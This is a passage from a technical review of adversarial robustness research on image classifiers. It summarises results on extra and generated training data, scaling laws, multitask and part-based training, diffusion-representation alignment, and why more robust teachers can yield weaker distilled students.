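Adding the extra data to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 55.4% to 62.5% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. The data helped against attacks only in combination with adversarial training. A network that Carmon and colleagues trained on the same pictures without attacks reached 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

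They also explain why robustness needs more data, using two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions. Suppose each measurement averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a lot of noise, and the classifier's weights are the average of its training examples (with the sign flipped for the second class). Let $n_0$ be the number of examples that gives reasonable clean accuracy, and suppose $d$ is 10,000 times $n_0$. With $n_0$ examples, each weight is 1 plus noise of size 10. On a clean input, most of this noise cancels, and the average score is $d$. But an attacker who can change each measurement by up to 0.5 can exploit the noise in every weight and lower the score by about $4d$. With 100 times as many examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to 1, and the attacker can lower the score by only about $0.58d$. Carmon and colleagues prove that the additional examples can be unlabelled.

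In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) used the extra data for pretraining. They trained a network adversarially on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then briefly on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.4%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. Pretraining without attacks gave no substantial robustness. When they adversarially retrained only the final layer for CIFAR-10, the network still reached 46.6% robust accuracy, so the robust features had carried over. Leaving out the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's robust accuracy by only about one point.

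The 57.4% figure is somewhat too high. Carmon and colleagues note that PGD with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set. Robust pretraining can also work without labels, as in Zhu and colleagues' contrastive-style training, though their results were weaker.

### Extra tasks and labelled parts

A network can also learn more from the same images if it is trained to predict more about them. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) rotated each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the rotation as well as the class. Stripes can be enough to identify a zebra, but telling whether it is upside down requires some information about its shape. Adding the rotation task to ordinary PGD training raised robust accuracy from 44.8% to 50.4% and lowered clean accuracy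 by 0.7 points. Adding it to TRADES, a stronger starting point, raised robust accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, offer a theory of why extra tasks should help. Let $r_c$ be the gradient of the loss on task $c$. If the gradients of $M$ tasks are independent and average to zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M} r_c\Big\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|r_c\|_2^2$$

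With 100 tasks, the gradient of the average loss is a tenth as long as a single task's, so an attack on the average loss achieves less. But an attacker can still target one task by following its gradient alone, and the theorem doesn't limit how well this works.

Mao and colleagues also tested such attacks on a network that outlined objects in street scenes, scored out of 100 by overlap with the true outlines. Without adversarial training, it scored 48.6 on clean images and 10.2 under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. Training it to also reconstruct the input image raised these scores to 49.6 and 11.2. They also tried pairs of tasks on indoor scenes, where reconstruction improved performance under attack on nine of the ten other tasks. This is some evidence that keeping more of the input helps, but the street-scene network still lost more than three quarters of its score under attack.

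Reconstruction helped less once the network also had adversarial training. Under an attack aimed directly at the overlap score, the adversarially trained network scored 17.1 with outlining alone, 17.4 with reconstruction added and 19.5 with depth estimation added. Depth estimation seems to have helped more than reconstruction, although none of these tests used AutoAttack.

Labelled parts give even more detailed supervision. *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses one network to assign each pixel to a part of an object and a tiny classifier to name the object from the resulting map. Training uses much more information than a class label provides, but the final classifier receives less than usual because the map shows shapes without texture. Combined with adversarial training, this design had higher clean and robust accuracy than a standard 50-layer network on three datasets.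 Li and colleagues consider such results consistent with their theorem about finer labels.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) points out that two-stage designs like this add many weights. It also warns that ROCK, another part-based model, includes a step with no derivative, so tests using attacks may have overestimated its robustness.

### Images from a diffusion model

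Diffusion models made it possible to enlarge a dataset without collecting any pictures. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers with TRADES on a mixture of real CIFAR-10 images and generated ones. They kept the number of images per training pass at 50,000, so the generated pictures added variety and not computation. The table gives AutoAttack scores for one network after 400 passes:

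| Generated images available | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, the network lost 9 points of robust accuracy late in training as it memorised its training set, a problem called robust overfitting. Half a million generated images were enough to stop this, so the network could keep improving for longer. With 20 million generated images, it reached 67.30% robust accuracy after 2,400 passes. A larger network trained with 50 million reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy.

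The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so its pictures can't add facts about cats or dogs beyond what those images and the generator's built-in assumptions provide. But they do supply more plausible variations than a classifier can memorise. The variations have to be realistic. When Wang and colleagues used crude pictures made in 5 generation steps instead of 20, robust accuracy with a million images fell from 63.35% to 57.78%. Standard hand-designed alterations, such as pasting a piece of one image into another, gave no improvement.

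### How far more data and size can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images, then fitted formulas to the results. For perfectly realistic images, their formula for the loss is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

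where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large the other two become. Less realistic images make $B$ and $E$ larger. The fitted formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on image sets they had left out of the fit.

The researchers used the formulas to choose better combinations of network size and data. A network with 79 million weights beat the previous best, which had 267 million, using the same training compute. Their largest run, on 500 million samples, produced the network with 73.71% robust accuracy that led RobustBench in April 2026. Within this one family of networks, the formulas predicted robustness without any term for what a representation contains, though size and data may help by making representations richer.

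The fitted value of $E$ implies that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the remaining 10% consists of images that no longer match their labels. They had GPT-4 and three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 test images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%.

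They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had left no recognisable object or produced a convincing picture of something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. Three labellers from one team can't establish exactly how many images are invalid, but excessive invariance is evidently a concern even at 8/255, because a network that kept the original label on all 727 would mostly disagree with people.

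### Copying a diffusion model's representation

Generated pictures use only the output of a diffusion model. Huang and colleagues also use its internal representation, as a target for the classifier during adversarial training. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(g(h(x+\delta)),\; r(x_t, t, y)\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AT}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, and $h(x+\delta)$ is the classifier's representation of the attacked image. The target $r$ is a frozen diffusion model's representation of the clean image $x$ with slight noise added. The noise level is $t$, and the class is $y$. A small network $g$, trained at the same time, translates between the two representations. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.2 in the main experiments.

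To do well on the second term, the classifier has to use the attacked picture to reconstruct much of what the diffusion model computes from the clean one. This is more demanding than TRADES, which only requires the class probabilities to stay the same. Huang and colleagues discard the diffusion model and $g$ after training, so the finished classifier is an ordinary deterministic network that AutoAttack can test properly. The extra term added about 4% to training time on CIFAR-10.

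They chose diffusion representations partly because these are more varied than those of adversarially trained networks. They measured how evenly the representations of different images spread over a sphere, and how close an image's representation stays to that of its attacked copy. Adversarial training brought the representations of an image and its attacked copy closer together, but made the representations of different images spread less evenly. Diffusion representations spread more evenly, and they were also more stable under attack than those of an ordinary classifier.

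The table shows accuracy before and after they added the alignment term. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the last column divides robust accuracy by clean accuracy:

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Correct answers kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% | 65.3% → 64.7% |
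| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% | 69.5% → 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% | 72.8% → 72.8% |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% | 75.6% → 75.7% |
| ImageNet, convolutional | 4 million | 74.40% → 76.30% | 54.34% → 56.42% | 73.0% → 73.9% |
| ImageNet, transformer | 4 million | 74.67% → 76.86% | 54.88% → 55.53% | 73.5% → 72.2% |

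Robust accuracy rose in every case, by more than the variation between repeated runs. The gains are much smaller than those from generated images, and other additions to adversarial training perform almost as well. One competing method scored 57.15% on CIFAR-10 without generated images.

The last column suggests that the aligned networks recognise more pictures, but that the pictures they recognise are about as easy to attack as before. Against $\ell_2$ attacks, which the networks hadn't trained on, alignment did raise the share of correct answers that survived attack on ImageNet, from 59% to 62% for the convolutional network and from 68% to 73% for the transformer. Adversarial training usually trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy, so improving both is an advance. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, adding a million generated images did increase the share of correct answers that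 survived, from about 64% to about 70%.

### Which targets help

Frozen diffusion features still need adversarial training. When Huang and colleagues re-tested the defence built on them, its robust accuracy was 17.3%, down from the reported 46.0%. They also adversarially trained the diffusion model's encoder directly as a classifier, which reached 55.76%, about two points less than an ordinary network trained to imitate the encoder.

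In a more informative test, Huang and colleagues trained the same encoder design on the same noisy images, but to classify them rather than remove the noise. Its clean accuracy was comparable to that of a linear probe on the diffusion features. Using this encoder as the alignment target gave a robust accuracy of 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without any alignment and 64.09% with the diffusion target. What the target network had to learn about the images therefore mattered, since imitating a second network trained on noisy images was not enough to produce the benefit. This agrees with the finding of Chen and colleagues that the same kind of network had no robustness when trained only to separate classes.

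It also mattered somewhat which diffusion model was used. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator not adapted to CIFAR-10, gave 63.60%, an improvement about a third as large as that from the model trained on CIFAR-10. So the model trained on more varied pictures was the less useful target here.

Huang and colleagues also tried DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2), a masked autoencoder and CLIP as targets on ImageNet, but training collapsed within the first few passes with each of them, even with $\lambda$ as low as 0.1. They suggest that these encoders never learned to keep their features stable on noisy images, so the target conflicts with adversarial training. A rich representation therefore isn't always a usable target, but the reason is still uncertain, because a different translation network or training schedule might have prevented the collapse.

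### More directions and fewer directions

Huang and colleagues then measured how many dimensions the classifiers used. They found the directions along which a network's representations vary most, kept only the top $K$, and passed the result to the final layer. The "clean" count in the table is the smallest $K$ that preserves 99% of the network's clean accuracy. The "robust" count is the $K$ that gives the highest accuracy on attacked images. All four networks have the same convolutional design and trained on CIFAR-10:

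| Training | Clean count | Robust count |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 14 | 9 |
| Adversarial, with alignment | 42 | 22 |
| Adversarial, with generated images | 11 | 11 |
| Adversarial, with both | 15 | 23 |

Alignment and generated images both made networks more robust, but alignment tripled the number of directions needed for clean accuracy, while generated images lowered it slightly. Generated images also produced by far the larger gain in robustness. The effective dimension of a representation therefore can't explain robustness by itself.

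A network can improve by learning useful features it was missing, which adds directions, or by no longer relying on quirks of its training images, which may remove some. Alignment plausibly does the first and generated images the second. Huang and colleagues suggest that the count may also be lower because generated images are easier to classify than real ones. The drop from 14 to 11 is small enough that retraining the networks might change it.

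Accuracy under attack first rose and then fell as more directions were restored, which appears to support discarding information. But the attack images seem to have been made for the full network, so an attacker who knew about the projection might succeed more often. MeanSparse, the add-on that suppresses small variations in features, lost its apparent gain when the attack took the add-on into account.

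Alignment and generated images both let sparse autoencoders reconstruct the representations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis had taken as a sign of less superposition. Alignment probably didn't do this by making the network use fewer directions, because the number of directions needed for classification rose. Only alignment made the features active in a single image point in more distinct directions. These measurements were made on trained networks, so they don't establish that less overlap caused the gain.

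### Robust fine-tuning of pretrained encoders

Broad pretraining was much more useful as a starting point than as a target. For their main ImageNet experiments, Huang and colleagues started with DINOv3's weights and adversarially trained the whole network for 100 passes. The transformer reached 54.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 7 points higher than one that started from random weights (48.06%). Alignment added only 0.65 points with the DINOv3 start and 2.18 without it.

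Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika had found that pretraining without attacks gave little robustness. The results may differ because DINOv3's pretraining was far broader, or because the later experiment retrained the network for much longer on attacked images. In both studies, robustness required adversarial training at some stage. Although a pretrained encoder is itself easy to fool, it seems to supply features that adversarial training can use, by selecting the stable ones and reshaping them.

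*PartImageNet++ Dataset* cites several studies in which the robustness of networks adversarially trained on ImageNet carried over to other tasks. These include outlining objects and recognizing new classes without examples of them, which is how people commonly use CLIP.

### When a more robust teacher makes a weaker student

Adversarial distillation, the student-and-teacher method that Takahashi and colleagues built on, gives a network another kind of detailed target: the teacher's class probabilities. These contain more information than a single label, and can indicate, for example, that a picture is probably a cat but looks a little like a dog. Yet a more robust teacher often produces a less robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace this to training images that the student can't learn to classify robustly.

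To find such images, they trained each of several architectures 60 times, using six methods with ten random starts each, and looked for CIFAR-10 training images that every run misclassified under attack. They found 8,979 for a small network designed for phones, 5,217 for an 18-layer network and 1,559 for a much larger one. Many of these images can therefore be recognised under attack, but smaller networks don't learn the features needed to do it.

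A two-class example shows how a confident teacher does damage. Let $m$ be the student's score for the right class on an attacked image, $\sigma(m)$ the probability it assigns to that class, and $q$ the teacher's probability. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - q$$

If the student can't detect the feature that identifies the image, its score stays near 0 and its probability near 0.5. If the teacher's probability $q$ is also 0.5, the gradient is zero and the image doesn't change the student. But if the teacher can detect the feature, $q$ is close to 1 and the gradient keeps pushing the student to raise its score, which it can only do by memorising the random details of that particular image.

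Lee and Chung prove this for a two-layer network whose weights they hold at right angles to one of two robust features. With the unsure teacher, the student's error under attack on new images of the learnable kind goes to zero. With the confident teacher, the student still learns the other robust feature correctly, but its error stays at about one half or more because an attacker can exploit the memorised noise. The proof assumes that the student cannot detect the missing feature at all, which is a stricter limit than a real small network has.

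On CIFAR-10, they compared two robust teachers across five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty by its entropy, which is 2.30 nats for an even guess among ten classes. Students of the teacher with an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack, while students of the teacher with an average entropy of 1.882 averaged 50.59%. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 84.33% and 85.10%. Across a wider collection of published robust networks, the teacher's own AutoAttack score was negatively correlated with the student's, while the teacher's entropy on these images was a good predictor of success.

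The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so entropy is not the only possible cause of the 10-point gap. Stopping training early would close much of the gap, because students of the confident teacher lost 7.2 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, while the others lost 0.5. A separate test gives better evidence that unlearnable images cause the harm. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share rose, students of a confident teacher became steadily less robust, while students of an unsure one stayed about as robust.
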